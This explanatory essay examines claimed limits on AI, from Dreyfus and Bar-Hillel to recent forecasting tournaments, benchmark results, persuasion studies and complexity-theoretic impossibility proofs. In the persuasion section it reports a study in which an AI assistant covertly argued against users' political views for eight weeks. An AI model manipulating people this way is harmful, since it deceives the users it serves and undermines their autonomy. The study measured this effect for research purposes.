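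AlphaGo needed neural networks as well as fast search to win at Go. The networks, trained on human games and on games AlphaGo played against itself, picked a few promising moves and judged the resulting positions. AlphaGo then searched those moves in depth. This is close to the two-stage thinking that Dreyfus had described in human players. He had identified what a good program would need but wrongly concluded that a digital computer could not supply it.

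Bar-Hillel had made an equally firm claim about language in 1960. His example was a story in which a child looks for a toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the pen is an enclosure because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel asserted that no "existing or imaginable program" could work this out, since it would need an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge about the world. He was right that the task requires knowledge, but current language models have absorbed that knowledge from text and handle the sentence easily.

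In 2012 Hector Levesque and colleagues proposed a test made of similar puzzles, worded so that simple statistics about text would not solve them. The best program in a 2016 contest got 58 percent right, not far above guessing. By 2019 neural networks trained on large amounts of text got about 90 percent.

### Limits of a method and limits of machines

The critics usually claimed both that the current method would fail and that no digital computer would succeed. The table separates these two claims.

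| Task | Method the critics doubted | Was the doubt justified? | What worked | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Search | No | Faster search with pruning | Programs beat every human player. |
| Go | Search | Yes | Search guided by neural networks | Programs beat every human player. |
| Translation | Dictionaries and grammar rules | Yes | Neural networks trained on text | Machines translate everyday text between major languages well, though people still check important documents. |
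| Speech recognition | Matching sounds by rule | Yes | Statistics, then neural networks | Programs transcribe clear speech about as accurately as people. |
| Handwriting | Rules for letter shapes | Yes | Neural networks trained on samples | Programs read most ordinary handwriting. |
| Theorem proving | Exhaustive logical search | Yes | Neural networks, often with automatic proof checkers | AI solves some problems that had defeated mathematicians. |

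Critics' claims about the method held in five of the six rows, but their claims about all machines failed in every row where they made one. We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, just as we can't from the famous limits outside AI, and robot dexterity would be a counterexample.

The claim about all machines does worse because, like any ceiling claim, it combines a judgment about the known method with one about every other method:

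P(no machine succeeds) = P(this method fails) × P(all others fail, given that this one does)

Suppose Dreyfus was justified in being 90 percent confident that hand-written rules would never handle language. If there was at most a 50 percent chance that nobody would find another method, he should have been at most 45 percent confident that computers would never handle language. His detailed criticism of the programs of 1965 was relevant almost entirely to the claim about hand-written rules.

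In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two schools of AI, one built on logic and problem solving, the other on statistics and learning. Simple neural networks, which belong to the second school, already existed when Hubert wrote the 1965 report, but nobody had the computing power and data to show what they could achieve.

Claims about what a method cannot do have also failed. Search mastered chess, and learning from text solved Levesque's puzzles, which were designed to resist it. In both cases, people had judged the method at a small scale, and it improved greatly when researchers gave it far more computing power. Lighthill thought faster computers could not help much against a combinatorial explosion. That was true of theorem proving by exhaustive search, but it was a poor general rule.

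The critics' record would look much better if they had put dates on their predictions. Rule-based translation disappointed its users for decades, and neural networks produced good general translation only around 2016. Someone who said in 1965 that no computer would translate well before 2000 would have been right, and would have given the Science Research Council better advice than Simon or Minsky could. In 1973 the council was deciding on grants for the next few years, so it did not need predictions about what computers would never do.

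## How have AI forecasts made since 2020 fared?

Since 2020, researchers have collected many AI forecasts that give probabilities and have deadlines a few years away. The forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of ability. Company leaders who promised a new kind of machine or worker by a certain year mostly set the date too early.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They answered 172 questions, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. By the end, neither group had changed the other's views much, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

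By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 questions were known, and the institute reviewed them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions were about AI tests. The table shows how likely each group had thought the actual results were.

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school competitions) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, high school to postgraduate) | 7.2% | 25% |
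| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, when they solved five of the Olympiad's six problems (Fortune, 2026). Giving this a 2.3 percent probability amounts to claiming, with almost 98 percent confidence, that AI would stay below that level until a given date. The specialists' forecast was better, but not by much, with a Brier score of 0.84 against 0.95 (lower is better).

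The same improvement in language models raised all four scores, so the evidence is closer to that of a single surprise, which favors the specialists by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the two groups' probabilities would favor them by about 65 to 1, but that would require the four results to be independent.

Forecasters had some warning that they might underestimate AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU. A year later, the actual scores fell in the far right tail of the forecasters' distributions. *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) adds that Steinhardt and other experts had also expected lower scores. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine learning researchers were better calibrated by the second year, while superforecasters still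 guessed too low. Those superforecasters seem to have been the ones in the tournament, so this is not separate evidence against them.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. In both fields the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more accurate for AI and less accurate for climate. This may be coincidence, since the AI and climate specialists were different people, but people who work on a technology could easily tend to expect a lot from it.

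Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, much as Wise had found for experts and non-experts of an earlier era. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that continues the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule must have done badly on the AI tests, where much changed. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but even the median did not beat trend extrapolation.

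### One year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 forecasters. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Test | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
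|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts missed by a wide margin only on Cybench. Some forecasters had argued that the test was hard without extrapolating from past scores, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores for hacking. The median forecast for FrontierMath was close partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24 percent. The median was about 30 percent below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10 percent too high afterward.

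Forecasters could also give a range that they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. Across the five tests, 81 percent of the ranges did, which is almost perfect calibration. The forecasters did worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue (roughly, the latest month's revenue times twelve) of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion, and only 58 percent of the ranges contained that figure. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, the yearly doubling or tripling that many of them assumed would have produced at most $19.2 billion.

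A larger project, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), now collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts in industry, universities and policy, and compares them with forecasts from superforecasters and the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was smaller than it sounds, because there were only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them.

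In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate. METR, a group that tests AI models, estimates this length. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8 METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

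The experts' forecast of an increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months, roughly the pace METR had estimated for the years since 2019. But progress had sped up in 2024. One panelist, Benjamin Todd, predicted six hours, which would take a doubling about every four months. Todd, who scored many such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), says his own earlier forecasts were often too low because they fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Extrapolating a trend is harder than it sounds because the forecaster has to decide which years count.

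### Exams and theorems

Phan and colleagues designed Humanity's Last Exam to test the limits of expert knowledge in many subjects. When they published it in early 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The newer model could use tools, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but tools cannot account for much of the gap.

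AI progress on FrontierMath was faster still. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the best score was 2 percent when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in late 2024, and that people expected it to stay below 5 percent for years. The paper's author helped with a harder set of problems that Epoch AI added within months. In August 2025 Todd forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026 and 97 percent for 2030, bolder predictions than most of the panel made. By September 2026 AI had reached 94 percent.

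Part of the trouble is the scale on which people continue a trend. A score cannot pass 100 percent, so equal steps in raw percentage points are unlikely to last. A common remedy is to track the logarithm of the odds:

L = ln(s / (1 − s))

The share of FrontierMath problems solved rose from 2 percent to 40.7 percent in a year, which raised its natural log-odds by 3.5, from −3.9 to −0.4. Nine more months at that rate would add 2.6 and bring the share to about 90 percent. A straight line through the raw scores gives only 70 percent. Two points make a poor trend, and it is easy to choose the better scale afterwards, but a forecaster could have done this calculation at the end of 2025.

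Almost nobody foresaw AI's progress in mathematics in 2026. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved only one without AI. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve such a problem. The panel's median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had put the chance at 7 percent by December 2027.

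In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, by showing that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several checking programs (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Earlier that year, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had correctly reported that neither people nor AI had made any progress on the hypothesis.

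How badly a forecast missed depends on its wording. The panel's question covered AI that "substantially assists", so it came true about fourteen years before the date to which the median expert had assigned a 60 percent probability. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires an AI "operating independently" and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035, and a proof that a mathematician found with Claude may not settle the question. No one can yet read the Riemann proof, either. Alpöge's attempt at a version for humans ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026). After OpenAI's own results, the company's Noam Brown cautioned that its model was not building new branches of mathematics, as quoted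 in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*.

### Gary Marcus's list

In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine. He gave GPT-2, an OpenAI language model that continued a user's text, the beginnings of simple sentences. It returned nonsense, and he concluded that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches". That August, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, the same way in *GPT-3, Bloviator*.

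In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that an earlier version of GPT-3 had failed, and published the answers in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*.

| Prompt | Answer in 2020 | Answer in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | Five | Three. Right |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | Four. Right |
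| Keys left at a pub, owner goes home | On an "old genie" in a tower | In a purse. Wrong |
| Bottle breaks and all the water runs out | Drops of beer remain | A third of a liter remains. Wrong |
| Drinking hydrochloric acid | You get sick of it | You probably die. Right |
| Dropping an anvil on your foot | The foot cramps | The foot bleeds. Doubtful |
| Language of someone from Mykonos | Creole | Greek. Right |
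| Language of someone from Trenton | Spanish | Spanish. Doubtful |
| Language of someone from Hamburg | English | German. Right |
| Grape juice in cranberry juice | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip to test the taste. Right |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take off the table's legs. Right |
| Lawyer with a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | The same, but with an apology. Half right |
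| Jack already has a top | He will get a top | He will like a bottom. Wrong |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner | "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner. Right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Wanders off to a cremation society | Ash makes it bitter. Right |

Alexander scored this as five to seven out of nine and 4.5 out of six. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 answered all fifteen prompts correctly when a user of the forum LessWrong tried them in 2023. Alexander had skipped a few items, such as completing "A is bigger than B. B is bigger than C." Models that can write checked proofs can easily do that too.

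Marcus replied to the 2022 test in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He accepted that later models no longer failed on some of his examples, but said the general problems remained, because the models still did not understand how the physical and social world works and anyone who tried could still make them fail. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures in GPT-4 within a day. Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, because he agreed that they would. People soon found that GPT-4 often gave the wrong answer when asked for the third letter of the third word in a sentence, possibly because such models read text in chunks instead of letters.

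Davis's sharper objection was that Alexander had retested only prompts that the older models got wrong, so he could not have noticed if the new model had become worse at others. Marcus and Davis (2020), in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, had counted 71 successes in 157 tests, or 45 percent, and warned that the tests were too haphazard for that number to mean much. As an illustration, if a model that had not improved got 45 percent of such prompts right at random, it would on average get nearly three of its six failures right on a second try. Alexander's count of 4.5 is higher, but six prompts are too few to show much.

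If GPT-4 had a 45 percent chance of getting each prompt right, its chance of getting all fifteen right was less than one in 100,000, so luck cannot explain its score. But the prompts had been on the internet for years, and GPT-4 may have seen them in training. One LessWrong user reworded a couple of them, and GPT-4 did just as well.

The items on the list are therefore poor evidence of a ceiling, and Marcus did not quite say that they were. His claim was about learning from text alone, and he exempted systems that combine a language model with explicit symbolic rules. Since then, companies have trained their models on much more than text prediction, and the Riemann proof needed a rule-based checker as well as a language model. That counts in his favor. But he also wrote in 2022 that models of this family, on their own, were "inherently weak" at understanding the world, and that judgment has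 held up poorly.

Marcus still thinks AI falls well short of people. In September 2026 he wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI still made things up and had solved approximately none of the ten harder challenges he had set at the end of 2024, some of which only exceptional people could meet. Two months later, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, he argued mainly that AI companies were still struggling to make a profit and that reliability might not improve quickly enough to justify the investment.

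### Arrival dates that passed

The forecasts that overshot often came from people with something to sell. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI, had settled five of its eleven predictions by September 2026. Only the Olympiad gold medal prediction was right. The four misses were Hinton's 2016 remark about radiologists and claims by three company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk said AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

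One in five is a poor score, but the boldest predictions tend to have the earliest deadlines, and the Ledger rates three of the six still open as on track. The misses also differ in size. Amodei's prediction probably came true about a year late at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes most of the code. Musk's was further off. In August 2026 he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which Marcus reads as the old claim with a new date. Musk's record on cars is worse. In 2016 he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and it did not. Another company, Waymo, now carries passengers in driverless taxis in several American cities.

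Todd's rule of thumb is that something a company leader predicts in six months will take six to eighteen. That is a smaller correction than the early pioneers' forecasts needed. Simon expected a computer chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario published in 2025, has done fairly well by this standard. Its forecasters estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described.

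Forecasts about jobs have been wrong more often than forecasts about test scores. Models passed the human baseline on RE-Bench in 2025, but that doesn't show they can do a researcher's job. Epoch AI points out that, unlike research on millions of lines of code, the benchmark's problems are tidy, give quick feedback and seldom have to run in parallel. In *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, an interview by the institute, the superforecaster compared AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because a service that expands city by city has to meet one set of regulations after another.

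Skeptics have made bad economic forecasts too. In November 2024 the commentator Ed Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology firms no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22 percent in both 2024 and 2025, as Luu shows in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

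High revenue shows that customers are paying for AI, but not that the economy has become more productive. Most of the forecasters Todd reviewed correctly expected no large effect on output or employment by now. A forecaster in 2024 who expected AI to struggle with research mathematics and to transform the economy by the end of 2026 would have been wrong on both counts.

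## What ceilings on AI are claimed today?

Today, people who expect AI to stop short of some level mostly give one of four reasons. Some think trained people already perform about as well as possible. A few say mathematics rules out human-like machines. Others think present methods lack something essential, or that energy, chips or data will run short.

### Are trained people already near the limit?

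Narayanan and Kapoor made the clearest claim of this kind in an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They think few real-world mental tasks are like chess, where human limits matter so much that AI far outperforms people. In his slides about the essay, Narayanan lists three kinds of limit on human ability: computational limits in chess, intrinsic limits in writing and limits of knowledge in medical research. More computing power helps a great deal with chess, but it cannot supply the result of a clinical trial that nobody has run.

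For example, they predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at "forecasting geopolitical events (say elections)", particularly when people work in teams, and especially when those teams have "simple automated tools". They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

In a later guide to *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that heavy computation gives a decisive advantage in chess but not in forecasting. The expected Brier score is the sum of (p − q)² and q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the event's probability given everything anyone could know at the time. Skill can shrink only the first part. If q is 10 percent for a set of questions and trained people typically miss it by five percentage points, their expected score is 0.0925. Perfect judgment would lower it to 0.09, an improvement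 of less than 3 percent.

But q depends on what the forecaster knows. If a machine read enough local news to divide those questions evenly into a group with a 2 percent chance and a group with an 18 percent chance, its expected score would fall to about 0.084. That gain is more than three times what perfect judgment could achieve with the old information. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better data, such as improved polls, lowers the unavoidable error. They expect trained teams to use the same data, which is plausible for an American election but less plausible for ten thousand small questions at once.

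Scott Alexander objected that evolution never selected people for good Brier scores, so there is no reason to think they have reached the best possible one. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they were not talking about biology, and that human ability includes training and tools and improves as the tools do. This reply makes their prediction harder to test. If a team may use the best AI as a tool, it can submit the AI's forecast unchanged, and the AI alone could win only if people made its forecasts worse by overruling them. The original phrase, "simple automated tools", seems to exclude the best AI, so it gives the fairer test.

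### Forecasting: a draw, with a disputed baseline

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset questions", which software generates from records such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market questions", which come from public prediction sites. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the data could no longer distinguish the best systems from the superforecasters.

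The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the answers of several models. On market questions, it ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in the preliminary results.

Parity here means only that the comparison found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, which does not prove that none exists. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap like the measured one about 41 percent of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15 percent. The institute also warns that the ranges of uncertainty overlap a good deal.

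The superforecasters also made their predictions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human benchmark stays the same. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although the best evidence from the company's own research is that teams beat individuals. Good Judgment also argues that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really data look-ups.

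Good Judgment's most serious objection is that AI systems may copy market prices, which would make them appear to forecast about as well as the market. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices that testers had shown it. Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times experiment on American interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market data.

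Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the answer. Its example of human superiority is also weak. In September 2025 its forecasters were 100 percent sure of a rate cut when market odds were in the low 90s, and the cut came. Moving from 92 to 100 percent reduces the squared error on one question by only 0.0064, and a forecaster who does this routinely will eventually be wrong and take the maximum penalty. Still, the institute concedes the point about the old baseline, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

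Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction has therefore not been refuted so far. People who believe in a limit near human performance and people who don't would both expect AI to match human forecasters at some point, but they disagree about what happens next. AI would refute the prediction if it clearly and repeatedly beat human teams with simple tools on geopolitical questions, without market prices to copy. Several years of AI scores staying at the superforecasters' level would support it.

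### Persuasion: AI beat the experts, at its own speed

The evidence on persuasion is worse for the claim. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three, each participant rated a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

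| Persuader | Average shift toward the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | About 9.7 |
| AI without limits | 13.9 |

None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI's average. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

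The AI's persuasive advantage over human debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write at a human length and pace. Debaters averaged 54 words a message and took about a minute and a half to reply, while the AI averaged 294 words and began almost immediately. Without limits, it made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could barely tell which persuaders had made factual errors.

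Narayanan and Kapoor had not grouped persuasion with chess, where a machine wins by working faster, but speed mattered a great deal in text conversations. However, their prediction was specifically about persuading people to act against their own interest, and only the donation results come close to testing that. Donating costs the giver money, but many people are glad to do it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the essay, discusses both predictions among those that are "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". That description is nearly right for persuasion in text but premature for forecasting.

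The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months.

Other experiments show how much persuasion depends on getting people to listen. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in two survey experiments with 19,145 responses that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But survey participants talk to the model because researchers pay them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead gave 3,160 American voters an AI assistant for everyday use. For some voters, it covertly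 argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

After eight weeks, the covert arguments had moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. One openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Part of the gap arose because the assistant mentioned basic income to only 60 percent of the covert group, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But if the whole effect came from that 60 percent, it would still average only about 0.06 standard deviations per person, so a passing remark is also much weaker than a sustained argument.

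Velez and colleagues had no human comparison, so their result can't show whether AI persuades better than people, but it does suggest a limit on how AI persuasion can be used. AI already persuades better than experts in a text conversation, but companies that want to change many minds still have to get people to have that conversation, and users would notice the attempt.

### Does a proof rule out human-like AI?

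van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, go much further. They say they have proved that nobody can build human-like AI by machine learning in any realistic amount of time. They conclude that any system built in the next few decades will at best be a "decoy".

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many perfect examples of human behavior as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, to find a program A of limited size. The program has to choose suitable behavior slightly more often than chance:

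Pr[A(s) is suitable] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

Here |Bₛ| is the number of suitable behaviors in situation s, |B| is the number of possible behaviors, and ε is a small margin. The proof has four steps.

1. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara studied a puzzle about a source of examples. Either some small program predicts the examples perfectly, or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. He proved that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.
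2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method that always worked.
3. Give her method the examples from Hirahara's puzzle, then test the program it produces on fresh examples. If the program beats chance, the first case holds. If it doesn't, the second case holds.
4. Her method would then solve Hirahara's puzzle efficiently. If no efficient method for NP-hard problems exists, neither does hers.

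The logic is sound for a method that has to work on every source of examples. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that step 3 requires such a method. Dr. Ingenia's method had to learn only from human behavior, but the proof gives it examples from an arbitrary source. A method could learn from human behavior and still fail on Hirahara's puzzles.

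Guerzhoy shows the gap by replacing "human behavior" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would prove that no machine can efficiently learn to label those photographs, which neural networks have done since 2012. It would also prove that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

A worst-case proof shows that no method solves every case of a problem efficiently, but particular cases may still be easy. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is NP-hard in general, yet it is easy if each condition involves only two statements. Human behavior has a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and speakers mostly follow grammar. Answers scrambled with a good secret code are hard to learn from, but nobody has shown that ordinary human behavior is like that.

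One way to repair the proof would be to argue that people can carry out any procedure, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy replies that people do long calculations with pen and paper, and that a learner who sees the intermediate steps has an easier task. Any repair would also need to define "human-like" exactly and cover learners whose design happens to suit human data, as some networks suit photographs. Guerzhoy does not claim that human-like AI is possible.

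van Rooij and colleagues anticipated the objection that current AI already seems human-like. They answer that its errors must be enormous across all possible situations, and that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it hard enough. The second half of that answer would excuse almost any result. It also matters that their target is resemblance to people. Even a valid theorem would not stop an AI from outperforming people at mathematics or programming by thinking quite differently.

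Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that the brain is a complex dynamic system, more complex than the weather, and that nobody can model such a system accurately enough to run it on a computer. They may well be right about modeling the brain, but their conclusion also requires that a machine model the brain to match what it achieves. Chess programs and aircraft are counterexamples to the general idea that a machine must model a natural system to match its abilities. In a 2019 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argued on mathematical grounds that learned models could not be extended to handle human dialogue in its full generality, a claim that is defensible today only because of the words "full generality."

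### A conjectured limit that fell

Mathematicians use "hard" both for limits they have proved and for limits they only suspect. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two hypothesized limits that theorists had relied on for years. One concerned 3SUM, the task of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The other concerned all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), the task of finding the shortest route between every pair of n places.

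The usual methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. After decades of only slight savings, theorists adopted the hypothesis that no method could lower either exponent. They then showed that, for many other problems, a faster method would also give a faster method for 3SUM or shortest routes.

Claude found a faster method for one of those other problems, about triangles in networks, which many had considered reliably hard. Claude took an old way of multiplying tables of numbers and left out the steps that only produced unwanted entries. The two authors, who had tried similar ideas with other formulas and failed, then simplified and strengthened Claude's method. Because of the links that theorists had read as evidence of difficulty, the improvement also applied to 3SUM, the routes and many other problems.

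The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, n² divided by n¹·⁹⁹⁹² is about 1.017, so the new method would save under 2 percent even if each of its steps took no longer than a step of the old one. It would halve the work only if n were about 10³⁷⁶, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. For practical purposes, n² steps is still the right estimate.

The related limits that mathematicians had proved still stand. One theorem shows that any method that works only by checking the signs of sums of three of the numbers needs about n² steps. The new algorithm uses other operations, so it does not contradict the theorem. Nobody has proved or disproved another famous hypothesis in the same field, which concerns the time needed to check whether a logical formula can be true.

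The argument about Dr. Ingenia also assumes, without proof, that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. This assumption has withstood far more attempts to disprove it than the one about 3SUM, and very few computer scientists expect it to fail. A much more likely flaw in the argument is the mismatch between arbitrary data and human data.

### Do language models lack something essential?

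Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, doesn't expect scaling up language models to produce machines that match people, but he expects other methods to do so eventually. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict what will happen in their surroundings and use those predictions to plan.

One of LeCun's arguments concerns errors. A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. If each has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and nothing brings it back, the chance that n of them stay on course is

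P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets 1 percent of words wrong, the chance that its answer is still free of errors is 37 percent after a hundred words and less than one in 20,000 after a thousand. This calculation is correct if errors are independent and cannot be undone. But current models reread their work, notice mistakes and try again, and in mathematics and programming they can run a checker. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge found with Claude in November 2026 runs to 17 million lines, which would have been practically impossible if errors built up as the formula assumes. Accumulating errors remain a reasonable worry for long tasks in which nothing reveals a mistake until much later.

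He also argues that text alone cannot teach a machine how the physical world behaves, because he estimates that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest language models have from text. The slow progress of household robots fits his argument, though companies now also train models on images, sound and video.

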